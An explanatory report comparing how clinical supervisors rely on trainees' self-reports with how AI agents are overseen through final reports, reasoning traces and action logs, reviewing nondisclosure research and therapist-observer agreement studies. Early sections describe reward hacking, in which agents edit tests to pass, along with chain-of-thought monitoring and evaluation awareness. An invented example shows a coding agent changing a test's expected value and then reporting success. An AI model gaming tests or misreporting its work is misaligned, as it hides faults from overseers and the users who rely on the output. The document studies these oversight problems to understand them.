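# Overseeing an agent through its own reports: evidence from clinical supervision and its bearing on AI

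## How a supervisor learns what happened: reports, traces and observation

Clinical supervision is the regular oversight of a therapist's or trainee's work by a senior clinician, who teaches and evaluates the supervisee and protects clients. The two typically meet every week to discuss the supervisee's sessions. Most of what the supervisor knows about those sessions comes from the supervisee, because the supervisor wasn't there. People who oversee AI systems are now in a similar position. A language model can work for hours on a programming task and then give its user a one-paragraph summary, and few users review all the work behind it. In both settings the overseer has to decide how far to rely on a self-report, meaning any account that an agent, human or AI, gives of its own conduct or reasoning. This report compares the two cases because psychotherapy trainers have faced this problem for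 decades and studied it closely.

### Why the supervisor is usually absent

The American Psychological Association (APA), in its *Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in Health Service Psychology* (2014), defines supervision as a collaborative relationship that extends over time and includes evaluation as well as support. Its four goals are to improve the supervisee's competence, monitor the quality of the service, protect the public, and control entry to the profession (gatekeeping). In August 2025 the association approved a revised text (APA, 2025), which keeps the premise that supervising is a distinct skill that needs its own training.

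Limited supervision time explains much of the supervisor's absence from sessions. CACREP's *Section 4* sets fieldwork standards for counselor-training programs seeking accreditation from the US Council for Accreditation of Counseling and Related Educational Programs. It requires interns to spend at least 240 hours with clients and to receive an average of one hour of supervision a week, alone or with one other student. An intern who spreads the 240 hours over thirty weeks sees clients for eight hours a week, which a supervisor could not watch in the weekly hour even if they spent none of it talking. Group supervision adds an hour and a half a week, which the intern may share with eleven others.

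Recordings can show a supervisor some of what reports leave out, and accreditors require either recordings or live observation. CACREP requires recordings or live supervision of students' work with clients. APA (2015) requires doctoral programs to include at least one direct observation in every evaluation period, which can leave all the other sessions unobserved. Direct observation means watching the work itself without relying on the worker's account. The rule accepts a supervisor in the room, a one-way mirror, a live stream or a recording, and a training site with a policy against recording must still comply.

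Direct observation seems to be less common beyond these minimums. *A guide for self-help guides*, which concerns clinicians who support clients through self-help programs, describes session recordings as "relatively rare in routine clinical practice", perhaps because of worries about data protection and what to do with the files later. This is the impression of experienced clinicians rather than a count. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that recording is not always feasible, so what supervisees choose to disclose remains a primary source for the supervisor. *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, the plan for a trial comparing supervision from video with supervision from students' verbal accounts, calls the verbal kind "supervision as usual", which also suggests that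 relying on verbal accounts is the usual practice.

### Teaching, protecting and judging in the same hour

A supervisor needs to hear about the worst moments of a trainee's week to teach the trainee and, more urgently, to protect clients. But the supervisor also decides whether the trainee passes, and those moments are evidence for that decision. Cook, Welfare and Romero (2018), who study counselors in training, describe this as a mixed message, because supervisors encourage trainees to bring whatever matters most to their growth and then use what they hear to evaluate them. The evaluation affects whether a trainee passes the internship, graduates and finds work.

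Educators try to soften this by separating formative feedback, given throughout the placement to help the trainee improve, from summative feedback, the formal judgment at the end of a training period. Goodyear (2014), in *Supervision As Pedagogy*, draws this distinction but repeats a caution that it can be more illusory than real. A trainee may admit an error in October in a conversation meant purely for learning, but the supervisor who hears it will also write the formal evaluation in December.

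Teaching also conflicts directly with protecting clients, because trainees learn by treating real clients, whom a more experienced therapist would treat better. APA's 2014 guidelines put the client first and the trainee's development second. ASPPB's *Supervision Guidelines* (2020), from the association of psychology licensing boards, similarly make protection of the public paramount. A supervisor can use this ranking to decide what to do once she knows of a conflict, but it gives the trainee no new reason to disclose one. Many trainees do withhold information, and the ranking arguably gives them a reason to be cautious, because a serious enough disclosure can lead to a remediation plan or dismissal.

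### What an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as running code or browsing. The model reads the task and writes text, some of which is commands. Surrounding software executes each command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command, until the job is finished or abandoned. The work leaves three kinds of text. The final report is what the agent tells its user afterwards. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is what the model writes while working towards an answer. The action record is the log of the agent's tool calls, their results and its outputs.

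Nobody can read all of this for every agent, so developers use monitors. A monitor is a person or, usually, a second model that reads traces or action records to detect misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that once a monitor flags something, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

The way people judge an AI agent's work also shapes the agent. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of tests, short programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, describes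 its version. The team takes a bug that people have already repaired in a public software project, separates the repair from its tests, and returns the project to its broken state. The model tries to repair the bug, and a script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team accepts a script only if it fails the broken project and passes the repaired one.

Such a script checks the finished program but not how the model produced it, so a model that finds a way to change the tests can earn the same reward as one that fixes the bug. Training will then make that shortcut more likely, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a set of programming problems to measure it, in which agents can easily edit the test files or write the expected answers straight into the program. Training can also distort the final report. If graders score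 what the user sees, training favors the reports they like, which may not be the most accurate.

### Who makes the record, when, and who grades it

For any source of information, clinical or technical, an overseer can ask who produced the record, whether it was made during the work or afterwards, and whether anyone grades its author on it.

| Source | Who produces it | When | Does anyone grade its author on it? |
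|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisee's account | The supervisee | After the session | Yes, the person listening |
| Recording or live observation | A device, or the supervisor | During the session | The supervisor grades the conduct on view, but the supervisee does not write the record |
| Agent's final report | The model | After the work | Often, where graders score what the user sees |
| Reasoning trace | The model | During the work | Usually not directly, though training still affects it |
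| Action record | The software that runs the tools | During the work | Graders may score the results of the actions, but the model does not write the log |

The basic parallel between the two fields is that the supervisee's account and the agent's final report have the same answers in every column. Someone who writes an account afterwards can choose what to include, and someone who is being graded has an incentive to choose what looks good. A model may have come out of training with a tendency to do the same. Goodyear borrows an analogy to show what this means for clinical training. A relative needs an operation, and one of the two available surgeons has never operated in front of a senior colleague, but has always worked alone and then tried to recall the steps for a superior. Few people would choose that surgeon, yet much psychotherapy training works this way.

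Recordings and action records differ most from reports because the worker does not compose them, although the worker's conduct determines what goes into them. However, a log entry shows only that a file changed, and the supervisor has to infer why. A therapist who knows about the camera may also work differently, which researchers call reactivity, and a model may detect that it is probably being tested, which they call evaluation awareness.

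A reasoning trace falls between a report and an observation. The model writes it in words and can leave things out, as it can in a report. But the model writes the trace during the work, which makes it more like an observation. On hard problems, the trace is part of the work because the model uses the text as working memory. The nearest clinical equivalent would be a therapist who could think through a difficult session only by talking into a recorder, without thinking much about who might listen later.

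The trace is also partly exposed to grading. Korbak and colleagues explain that developers of reasoning models usually reward the final answer and not the trace, so the trace may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. But the same parts of the model may produce both, so training the answer to look good can also change the trace. Human raters who see the trace may let it influence their scores. Some developers also grade the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or tidier, which makes the trace more like a report. Users of some products see only a summary of the trace, which adds another layer of selection between them and the work.

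A trace can be judged by its faithfulness or its monitorability. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation or trace reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer a property of an agent's behavior from what the monitor is shown. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that no one can measure faithfulness directly, because no one can yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Monitorability is a weaker requirement. A trace that omits half of what went on inside the model is not very faithful, but if the remaining half includes a plan to tamper with a test, a monitor can still catch the tampering.

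### Withholding, misstating and not knowing

Two invented cases will help to show how reports fail. In the clinic, a trainee is treating a man for depression. Halfway through a session he remarks that his family would manage perfectly well without him. Her clinic expects her to ask at that point, in plain words, whether he has thought about suicide. She goes on to his homework instead. Two days later she meets her supervisor. (The example is not far-fetched: Apostol and colleagues mention incomplete risk assessments among the mistakes that trainees have kept from supervisors.)

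In the other case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that calculates refunds. One test keeps failing. After two honest attempts to fix the calculation, the agent opens the test file and changes the expected refund to the wrong figure the program produces. Every test now passes, and the agent writes its final report.

The trainee or the agent may know what happened and withhold it. The trainee tells her supervisor that the client was low but had done his homework, and that they spent the session on it. The agent reports that it has revised the refund calculation and that all tests pass. Both reports are true but omit the one fact that matters. In clinical supervision, a supervisee's withholding of relevant information from the supervisor is called nondisclosure. It is intentional when the supervisee knew the information and chose not to share it.

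A trainee or an agent may instead knowingly misstate what happened. A trainee may say that she asked a client about suicide and the client said no, when she never asked. An agent may write that it left the test files unchanged when it had edited them. Withholding often turns into lying under questioning, because when a supervisor asks "Did you check for risk?", a trainee who didn't must either admit it or lie.

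A trainee may also not know that her report is incomplete or wrong. She may have taken the remark for tiredness and seen no reason to ask anything. She may even believe that she did ask, because she asks most clients and has confused one session with another. Goodyear notes that even a supervisee who means to be accurate has to put a very complex set of interactions into words, and APA's 2014 guidelines list the limits of human memory alongside self-protection as causes of inaccurate reports. The guidelines also describe "metacompetence", the ability to know what one does not know. A beginner with too little of this ability cannot report gaps she is unable to notice. Researchers look for such gaps by having the therapist and an independent rater score the same session for fidelity, which is how closely the therapist delivered the treatment as intended. They often express the agreement between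 the two as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect.

Saying that a model "knows" about the edit means only that the text from which it writes its report contains that information and that the model can use it. An agent can lose the information on a long job, because the surrounding software may condense earlier work into a summary to save space. If the summary omits the change to the test, the final report will omit it too.

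Some cases are borderline. Cook and colleagues observe that trainees cannot always tell which details are important, so a trainee might remember the client's remark but not think it worth mentioning. An agent might likewise treat the edit as routine tidying. Either could report the fact but has not recognized its importance, so a direct question would probably bring it out.

Different failures can produce identical reports. The trainee who hides the remark and the trainee who never noticed it both talk about the homework. The trainee who lies about asking and the one who misremembers both say they asked. These failures need different remedies. A supervisor can reduce withholding by making it less risky to admit things or by asking specific questions. Questions do little against deliberate misstatement unless the supervisor can check the answers against an independent record. A trainee who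 does not know what she missed cannot report it, so someone else has to notice the omission and teach her to recognize the cue.

The recording shows that the trainee never asked about suicide, and the action record shows that the agent edited the test file. Neither of these independent records establishes which failure lies behind the report. The agent's trace may help. If it includes a line about changing the expected refund because the calculation will not come right, and that line was still available when the agent wrote its report, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The trainee leaves no such text, so even after listening to the recording, her supervisor would have to ask her why she moved on.

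## What trainees know and do not tell their supervisors

Researchers have asked trainees, usually anonymously, what they knew about their work and kept from their supervisors. Most admit to withholding something. Published figures range from 21% of supervision sessions to 97% of trainees, and much of the variation comes from how researchers asked the question. Fewer trainees admit to hiding a clinical mistake, the kind of withholding most likely to affect a client.

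### How many trainees withhold something

Much of the later work builds on a survey by Ladany, Hill, Corbett and Nutt (1996). They asked 108 trainees, most of them doctoral students in counseling or clinical psychology, what they had withheld during their current period of supervision and why. Of these, 97.2% had withheld something, on average about eight things over fifteen sessions. Foskett (2018), in *Understanding Supervisee Nondisclosures in Supervision with Videorecording Review*, notes that such surveys may have required trainees to recall up to a year of meetings.

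Later authors disagree about what the 97.2% refers to. Apostol and colleagues apply it to trainees who hid negative feelings about their supervisors, while Cook and colleagues and Foskett apply it to trainees who withheld anything at all. The broader reading is almost certainly right, because Ladany and colleagues had a separate figure for negative reactions to the supervisor, which *Supervisees' experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision* (Žvelc and Žvelc, 2021) gives as 90%. So 105 of the 108 trainees could think of at least one thing, large or small, that they had left out over months of meetings. Such a high share is perhaps unsurprising, because the criterion is so easy to meet.

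Yourman and Farber (1996) asked how often trainees withheld things, which partly avoids this problem. Between 30% and 40% did so at least occasionally. *Discrepancies Between Beginning Psychotherapists' Clinical Self-Perceptions and Their Presentation to Supervisors*, in Psychotherapy Bulletin, reports that 47% of trainees in the same study said that, with moderate to high frequency, they told their supervisor what he or she wanted to hear. Some of that is probably misstatement and some is only agreeing too readily with a supervisor's opinion, but the percentage does not separate the two.

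Mehr, Ladany and Caskie (2010) asked 204 trainees about only their most recent supervision session and offered six categories of nondisclosure, with examples. Of these trainees, 84.3% had withheld something, and the average was 2.7 things, about five times the rate per session in the 1996 survey. The more plausible explanation is that people soon forget most of the small things they leave out, and that a list of examples shortly after the session reminds them. Trainees are unlikely to have become five times as secretive in fourteen years.

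Žvelc and Žvelc also asked about single sessions and got a far lower figure. Fifty supervisees in Slovenia, from beginners to experienced therapists, filled in a questionnaire after each of two consecutive sessions. The researchers told them that people do not always share everything in supervision and asked whether they had preferred to keep anything to themselves. The supervisees answered yes for 19 of 90 sessions, or 21%. The question included no categories or examples, so people may have reported only what seemed important to them. The Slovenian supervisees were also older (41 on average, against 29 in the American study), and their training institutes evaluated them less formally. The figure may also be low because the supervisors chose who received the questionnaire and may have picked people they got on with. All ten supervisees who later gave interviews said they had withheld something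 at some point in their supervision.

Cook and colleagues used a stricter criterion in 2018. They asked counseling students on internship to describe a time when they had decided not to tell their current site supervisor something they thought was significant. Of 110 students, 66 (60%) gave an example. The researchers excluded another 42 who had started the questionnaire but left the open questions blank. If none of the 42 had anything to report, the share would fall to 43%.

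Cook, Welfare and Jones followed this in 2020 with a survey of 107 prelicensed counselors, who have finished their degrees but must work under supervision until they qualify for a license. Fall and Sutton (2004), cited in the survey paper, found that prelicensed counselors relied on self-report in supervision 80% of the time. The 2020 questionnaire listed thirty kinds of information, and respondents rated each from 1 (fully disclosed) to 7 (decided not to disclose). On at least one item, 95.3% had withheld something. However, the researchers counted every rating from 2 to 6 as partial withholding, so the 95.3% would include a counselor who told her supervisor about nearly all of her mistakes. 53.3% had completely withheld at least one kind of information. Only 10.5% of the people who received the survey returned a usable copy, and it is hard to guess whether secretive counselors or aggrieved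 ones were more likely to reply.

Nearly all trainees say they have withheld something from their supervisors, but the share drops to a little over half when researchers ask about something significant or something completely withheld. The lower figure still represents a lot of trainees, and it is a better basis for judging how far a supervisor can rely on what she hears.

### What they leave out

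In most of these studies, complaints about the supervisor are what trainees withhold most often. In the 2020 survey, six of the 77 counselors who had reacted negatively to their supervisor's behavior or attitudes had fully told the supervisor about it. Two of the 44 who had doubted their supervisor's competence had fully disclosed their doubts. The thirteen items that respondents most often withheld completely all concerned supervision rather than clients.

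Trainees who hide a conflict with their supervisor sometimes go on to hide casework as well. Foskett describes a survey of 158 doctoral students in clinical psychology by Moskowitz and Rupert (1983). Among those who kept a conflict with their supervisor to themselves, a third became selective about the case details they reported. A quarter pretended to follow the supervisor's advice and did something else, so their supervisors would have been advising on a treatment that was not taking place.

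Trainees also hold back personal matters. About half of the prelicensed counselors had withheld a personal issue at least in part. Ladany and colleagues saw some good in this, since trainees have to set priorities for a weekly meeting with limited time. A private matter becomes relevant when it affects the therapy. One student in the 2018 study did not tell her supervisor that a client reminded her of her late mother, because she did not want to talk about her grief.

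Trainees also commonly leave out doubts about their own ability, although the gap between what they feel and what they report seems modest. In a study published in Psychotherapy Bulletin, Farber and Coren asked 133 beginning therapists whether they experienced each of 32 feelings and behaviors more or less than they let their supervisors know. A score of 4 meant that experience and report matched, and 7 meant that they felt it far more than they disclosed. The largest gaps were for anxiety (4.68), uncertainty (4.53) and feeling overwhelmed (4.50). Farber and Coren concluded, with some surprise, that beginners are generally honest about their clinical experience. That seems fair for the average trainee, but supervisors have to worry about individuals, and anxiety scores ranged from 2 to 7, so at least one trainee was hiding a great deal of anxiety.

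The evidence on clinical mistakes is less consistent. Apostol and colleagues cite a finding by Ladany and colleagues that about 44% of trainees had withheld a mistake. In the 2018 study, 15 of the 66 examples were mistakes. That is 14% of the whole sample, but each student described only one incident, so others may have withheld mistakes and written about something else. In the 2020 survey, 31 counselors (29.0%) had disclosed their mistakes only in part, and one (0.9%) had decided not to disclose them at all. Walsh and colleagues (2002) asked participants to think of a clinical mistake they had made and list whom they had told, and 90% had told a supervisor. Žvelc and Žvelc contrast this with the other findings, but the mistakes that come to mind easily may well be ones that people have already discussed with someone.

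| Study | Who answered | What the researchers asked about | Withheld anything | Withheld a clinical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladany and colleagues (1996) | 108 trainees | Current period of supervision | 97.2% | About 44% |
| Walsh and colleagues (2002) | Not comparable with the other samples | One remembered mistake | – | About 10% |
| Mehr, Ladany and Caskie (2010) | 204 trainees | Most recent session, with six categories | 84.3% | – |
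| Cook and colleagues (2018) | 110 counseling students | One significant thing withheld from the current site supervisor | 60% | 14% (gave a mistake as their example) |
| Cook and colleagues (2020) | 107 prelicensed counselors | Thirty listed items, current supervisor | 95.3% at least partly, 53.3% fully | 29.0% partly, 0.9% fully |
| Žvelc and Žvelc (2021) | 50 supervisees | Session just finished, no categories | 21% of sessions | – |

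Judging by these figures, trainees appear to tell their supervisors about most of the mistakes they recognize, though a sizable minority leave out at least part of one. Complete concealment of mistakes looks rare in the 2020 survey, but withholding was common on other items in the same survey. Of the 44 counselors who had behaved unprofessionally with a client, 29 had held back some or all of it, as had 49 of the 66 who had had an unfavorable interaction with a client. When asked about a "clinical mistake", counselors may think of the errors they took to supervision because they wanted help, while a bad interaction with a client may be easier to leave out.

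The percentages also count every mistake equally. The examples from 2018 include late case notes, but also a student's failure to assess a chronically suicidal client for suicidal thoughts during a session. Another student wrote that she had endangered a client through lack of knowledge. Very few cases like these would matter more than all the late paperwork, and none of the surveys estimates how common they are.

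### Why they keep quiet

The most common reason for withholding information in the 2018 study was impression management, the wish to look good to the supervisor, which accounted for 13 of the 66 examples. Eight examples each came from embarrassment or other negative feelings, the belief that the matter was unimportant, and a low opinion of the supervisor's competence or availability. Ladany and colleagues had found much the same reasons in 1996, when the leading ones were unimportance, privacy, negative feelings and a poor relationship with the supervisor.

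Trainees can keep worrying about evaluation after the placement ends because, as Foskett points out, they need good references later and the supervisor may become a colleague in the same small professional network. One student in the 2018 study feared her supervisor would not trust her with future clients.

Shame can also keep a trainee quiet, even when she expects no penalty. Farber, quoted in Psychotherapy Bulletin, argues that therapists work with their own capacity to care for and relate to people, so admitting trouble with the work can feel like admitting to being a lesser person. *Predoctoral Interns' Nondisclosure in Supervision* (Hess, Knox and colleagues, 2008) reports interviews with 14 psychology interns near the end of a year-long placement. One intern, called Pat in the paper, liked a client so much that he wished they could be friends. He described his supervisor as one of the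 best he had ever had, but he kept the feeling to himself because he was embarrassed and thought the supervisor would conclude that he had trouble keeping professional boundaries.

The reason "It didn't seem important" is harder to interpret. Sometimes it is a reasonable judgment, as with the student who fell behind on her case notes and caught up quickly. Another student, whose client made sexual remarks to her, told herself that she had misunderstood him and that he would stop if she ignored it. The researchers classed this too as perceived unimportance, though she seems to have been hoping the problem would go away. One of the Slovenian supervisees described the same habit more frankly as putting one's head in the sand. These cases fall between withholding and not knowing, and a direct question might bring the fact out.

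Some trainees stay silent because they disagree with what the supervisor would do. A school counseling student knew that a pupil had begun to injure herself again. The student's supervisor would have had to tell the principal, who would have told the parents. The student judged that the injuries were not life-threatening and that the pupil would stop confiding in her if the parents were told. Another student said nothing about a client's pregnancy for similar reasons. Neither was protecting a grade, so making it safer to admit mistakes would not have changed their minds. They had correctly understood the likely response and wanted to prevent it. By staying silent, they also made a decision about a client's safety that was the supervisor's responsibility.

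### What a good relationship changes

The usual advice to supervisors is to build a better relationship with trainees. The evidence that this leads them to disclose more is reasonably consistent, but it is weaker for clinical matters than for complaints about supervision.

Hess and colleagues recruited interns to describe something they had withheld, so their study cannot show how common withholding is, but it does show how withholding differs between relationships. The eight interns who had a good relationship with their supervisor typically described one difficult moment in an otherwise satisfying year, and most of them had hidden something clinical, such as feelings about a client or a mistake they thought they had made. The six who had a poor relationship described many incidents, mostly to do with the supervisor. An intern called Alex had tried to discuss her reactions to clients but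 stopped after the supervisor dismissed them. Interns in both groups typically mentioned evaluation and negative feelings as reasons for withholding. Those with a good relationship seem to have had fewer grievances to hide, but most of them still withheld something about their clinical work.

Survey researchers usually measure the relationship between supervisor and trainee as the supervisory working alliance, which combines their emotional bond with their agreement on the goals and tasks of supervision. *Supervisor Self-Disclosure, the Supervisory Alliance, and Trainee Willingness to Disclose* (Mehr and Daltry, 2021) asked 143 psychology interns to rate this alliance and how likely they would be to discuss each of thirteen kinds of issue with their supervisor. The two ratings had a correlation of .53, so differences in the alliance accounted for about 28% of the variation in willingness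 to disclose.

That correlation is substantial for a survey of this kind, but it doesn't establish cause. The interns rated both the relationship and their willingness to disclose in one sitting, so a generally contented intern would tend to score high on both. What they were willing to say may also differ from what they had said. Withholding could also damage the relationship. In the interviews, interns with poor relationships reported that withholding had made those relationships worse and left them less open and less invested in supervision. Each probably reinforces the other, but a survey taken at one time cannot show how much.

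Mehr and Daltry also cite a study by Gibson and colleagues (2019), in which the supervisory alliance accounted for 24% of the variation in what trainees withheld about supervision, but only 3% of the variation in what they withheld about clinical work. Part of the 24% may be close to circular, because a trainee who gets on badly with her supervisor has more complaints to withhold. The 3% matters more for protecting clients. A supervisor who has a warm relationship with a trainee should expect to hear more about how supervision is going, but on this evidence she has little reason to assume that she is hearing about the cases.

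Supervisors often talk about their own failures to encourage openness, and they believe it works. Interns with good supervisory relationships told Hess and colleagues that it would have helped. Mehr and Daltry, however, found that interns who thought their supervisors disclosed more about themselves were no more willing to disclose once the alliance was taken into account. Even without that adjustment, the correlation was only .14. Their questionnaire combined clinical failures with intimate personal information, though, and earlier interviews suggest that trainees find some personal disclosures inappropriate. It could not isolate the effect of a supervisor describing a mistake like the trainee's own, which could still help.

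Asking more questions is a simpler remedy. The interns with good relationships typically said that they might have spoken up if the supervisor had asked about the incident. In the 2010 survey, 83% of trainees who withheld something had done so passively, meaning that neither they nor the supervisor raised the subject. It seems, then, that supervisors could learn a good deal by asking. But trainees can also lie when asked. One student in the 2018 study wrote that when her supervisor asked whether anything was getting in the way of their relationship, she falsely said no. And the interns with poor relationships mostly said that nothing would have helped them disclose, or that they did not know what would.

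Other predictors are less settled. Mehr, Ladany and Caskie found that more anxious trainees withheld more, but their later study did not confirm a link between anxiety and willingness to disclose. Older supervisees in Slovenia reported withholding less, whereas Yourman and Farber found no connection with age. Cook and Welfare (2018) found that trainees who tend to keep their distance from other people withheld more, which suggests that some of the difference comes from the trainee and would persist if she changed supervisors.

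In 2025, Apostol and colleagues combined interview evidence from eight qualitative studies with 180 participants. They concluded that trainees don't just react to a fear of judgment, but also assess how receptive a supervisor is, weigh the risks, and stay silent when openness seems unsafe or pointless. Trainees are more likely to stay silent with supervisors who seem all-knowing, inflexible or unwilling to share their own experience. These findings fit the individual accounts well, but they are not entirely new evidence. One study supplied 110 of the 180 participants, the same number as in the 2018 study of counseling students, so the synthesis probably draws heavily on that study.

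All of these findings are associations or people's own explanations. None of these researchers randomly assigned supervisors to ask more questions, disclose more, or grade less, and then measured how much their trainees told them. The resulting advice is sensible, and much of it takes little effort to try, but its effect on disclosure is still mostly inferred.

### How much of it matters, and what the surveys miss

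Some withholding is harmless. Yourman (2003) argues that a trainee who held nothing back might have weak personal boundaries. Foskett describes a two-year study of supervisory relationships in which one trainee never told her supervisor about her negative reactions, and the relationship improved anyway.

The evidence that withholding harms clients is thin, although the concern is reasonable. Interns told Hess and colleagues that they had been more anxious and less helpful with clients afterwards. Pat thought his work with the client he liked had suffered because he had no advice on how to handle it. But these are the interns' own impressions, and nobody asked the clients. Žvelc and Žvelc asked ten supervisees how their next therapy session had gone. The five who had withheld nothing all described a good influence from supervision. Of the five who had withheld something, one described a good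 influence, one described a mixed influence, and three gave inconclusive accounts. Ten interviews are too few to settle the matter, especially since the researchers had chosen people whose experience of supervision was very good or very bad.

The surveys also rely on self-report, the same kind of evidence their findings cast doubt on. Hess and colleagues acknowledge the irony of asking people to disclose what they had chosen not to disclose. Anonymity helps because trainees can't be failed for their answers, but it does little about shame, and a trainee who has done something seriously wrong still has reasons to leave it off any form. Psychotherapy Bulletin raises the same concern about its survey of beginners, who reported disclosing their erotic feelings to supervisors almost exactly as much as they felt them. They may have been candid, or the same reticence may have shaped what they told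 both their supervisors and the survey. The surveys may therefore overstate how much withholding matters by counting trivial omissions, and also undercount serious ones.

These studies also rely on memory. A trainee asked in June why she said nothing in November may construct a reason that makes sense to her now. Foskett tried to reduce this problem by showing trainees a video of their own supervision session and asking what they had held back at each point, but the study included only three trainees.

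Even a completely honest respondent with a perfect memory could list only what she had noticed. A trainee who misread a client's remark about his family as a sign of tiredness would have nothing to report on any of these questionnaires, and the researchers would count her as fully open with her supervisor. Finding such errors requires comparing the therapist's account with a recording of the session.

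## What therapists report compared with what recordings show

Some researchers check therapists' written notes against a transcript of the session, and others compare therapists' fidelity ratings with those of trained observers. The notes are mostly accurate but leave out a great deal, and therapists tend to rate their own work too high.

### Notes compared with transcripts

In some kinds of training, the supervisor has little information about a session except the trainee's notes. Creaser (2015), in *A Comparison of Audio Recordings and Therapistsʼ Process Notes*, describes how trainees in child psychoanalytic psychotherapy in Britain write up their sessions from memory and bring the notes to weekly supervision. Creaser found only a few studies that had checked such notes against a recording.

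In the earliest of these studies, in the 1940s, Covner compared notes and recordings for 51 sessions by 20 counselors, who knew he would check their notes for accuracy. Between 75% and 95% of what they wrote was correct, but more than 70% of the session material was missing. Some notes also had events in the wrong order or left it unclear who had said what.

Bonnin's 2011 doctoral study is closer to supervision, because the therapists were students. Three of them each wrote up six sessions, with half an hour for each. Bonnin and four assistants divided the transcripts into separate pieces of information and found an average of 358 per session. The students left out 57.2% of these, or about 205 per session. They distorted about nine and added just under three that were not on the recording. A supervisor reading these notes would seldom find a false statement, but would miss more than half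 of what was said.

These omissions may matter less than they seem to, since people repeat themselves and a supervisor who has an hour for several clients doesn't want every sentence. Creaser also describes a study by Wolfson and Sampson (1976), who compared one analyst's notes with tapes of the same treatment. The analyst recorded fewer of the patient's memories of his parents than the tapes contained and combined some of them, but the notes still showed how those memories changed during the treatment. Notes may therefore be good enough for following the general direction of a therapy.

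Omissions matter more if they tend to favor the therapist, as one did in an example from Covner. A counselor who was trying to persuade a client to visit a university dean told him that the dean had a very good-looking secretary and joked that the visit would be worth it for her alone. The counselor then explained that he himself was married. His notes on the exchange read "Also urged him to see Dean". This is true, but it would give a supervisor no reason to ask more.

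A later study of therapy for depressed adolescents gives some support to this worry. According to Creaser, the researchers reported that therapists' notes were essentially accurate about themes, sequence and "orthodox" interventions, but omitted some less orthodox ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers gave no figures and did not explain how they made the comparison. One of the therapists, Cassidy, listened to a tape a few months into a treatment and was surprised by how different the session was from what she remembered. She realized that she had begun to relate to her patient as his mother did, which she could not have told a supervisor earlier because she had not noticed it.

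### How well therapists and observers agree

Fidelity studies cover more sessions but focus more narrowly on how much the therapist used each technique in a treatment. In *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026) analyzed 165 sessions by 18 therapists, recorded at a community clinic in New York City between 2007 and 2012. The therapists practiced systemic family therapy, which treats a person's difficulties as part of a wider pattern of family relationships. They saw one person alone in 98 of the sessions and several family members together in the other 67.

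The therapists had three hours of training on the rating form. Immediately after each session, they rated their use of seven techniques from "not at all" to "extensively". Two observers, who had trained for two months, later rated the same techniques from the recording. The observers agreed closely with each other, with an ICC of 0.88 for the total score and between 0.63 and 0.88 for the individual techniques. Therapists could not be expected to agree with the observers much more closely than the observers agreed with each other.

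For the total score, the ICC between therapists and observers was 0.76, which researchers conventionally call excellent. It was 0.71 for individual sessions and 0.67 for family sessions. (The overall figure is higher than either partly because it mixes the two kinds. Observers found more family therapy in the family sessions, and a therapist hardly needs a good memory to know that the family was there.)

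Agreement on particular techniques varied much more. The ICC was 0.72 for parental monitoring and family rules, but 0.31 for core relational themes (exploring matters such as trust or loyalty that lie behind everyday quarrels), 0.30 for explaining what is normal for an adolescent, and 0.26 for preparing someone for a future family session. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Marino and colleagues point out that a total score is usually more reliable than its parts because random errors cancel when the parts are added together. That is a good reason to use the total in research, but a supervisor usually needs to know about a particular technique in a particular session.

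### Why agreement in ranking is not accuracy

The ICC can be high even when a therapist consistently exaggerates. If observers score four sessions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the therapist scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, because correlation measures only whether the scores rise and fall together. Yet the therapist has overstated every session by a point, and has reported using the technique in a session where the observers saw none of it.

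Marino and colleagues used the one-way ICC, which is stricter because it counts any difference between the two raters as error. It compares how much the sessions differ from one another (B) with how much the two ratings of the same session differ (W). With two raters, the formula is (B − W) / (B + W). In the example, the average ratings for the four sessions are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so B = 3.33. The two ratings of each session are always one point apart, so W = 0.5. The ICC is therefore 2.83 / 3.83, or about 0.74, which is at the top of the range that researchers call good, even though no rating is correct.

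The result also depends on how varied the sessions are. If the observers had scored them 1, 1, 2 and 2 and the therapist 2, 2, 3 and 3, the therapist would still overstate every session by exactly one point, but B would fall to 0.67 and the ICC to 0.14. The sessions are more alike, so the same error is larger relative to the differences between them. An ICC therefore needs to be read together with the average scores.

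Marino and colleagues compared the averages too:

| Technique | Individual sessions: observers | Individual sessions: therapists | Family sessions: observers | Family sessions: therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental monitoring and family rules | 2.06 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 3.04 |
| Preparing for a family session | 1.19 | 1.99 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Coaching family members as they interact | – | – | 2.53 | 2.06 |
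| Family communication and attachment | 2.90 | 2.19 | 3.71 | 3.25 |
| Explaining normal adolescent development | 1.39 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Helping a family member present to change | 1.50 | 1.22 | 2.15 | 1.93 |
| Core relational themes | 1.54 | 2.39 | 1.96 | 3.06 |
| Total score | 1.77 | 2.05 | 2.27 | 2.45 |

(The paper gives the scale as 0 to 4, but some of the published averages and spreads would fit a scale of 1 to 5 better. The gaps between therapists and observers are the same either way.)

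On the total score, therapists overestimated their work in individual sessions, but in family sessions the difference between their reports and the recordings was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they thought the presence of relatives might lead therapists to overestimate how much family therapy they were doing. They suggest that having the family present makes the work easier to see. A therapist who coaches a mother and son through an argument knows she has done it, and anyone listening to the tape can hear it. When she sees the son alone, she may think about his family throughout the session but say little about them.

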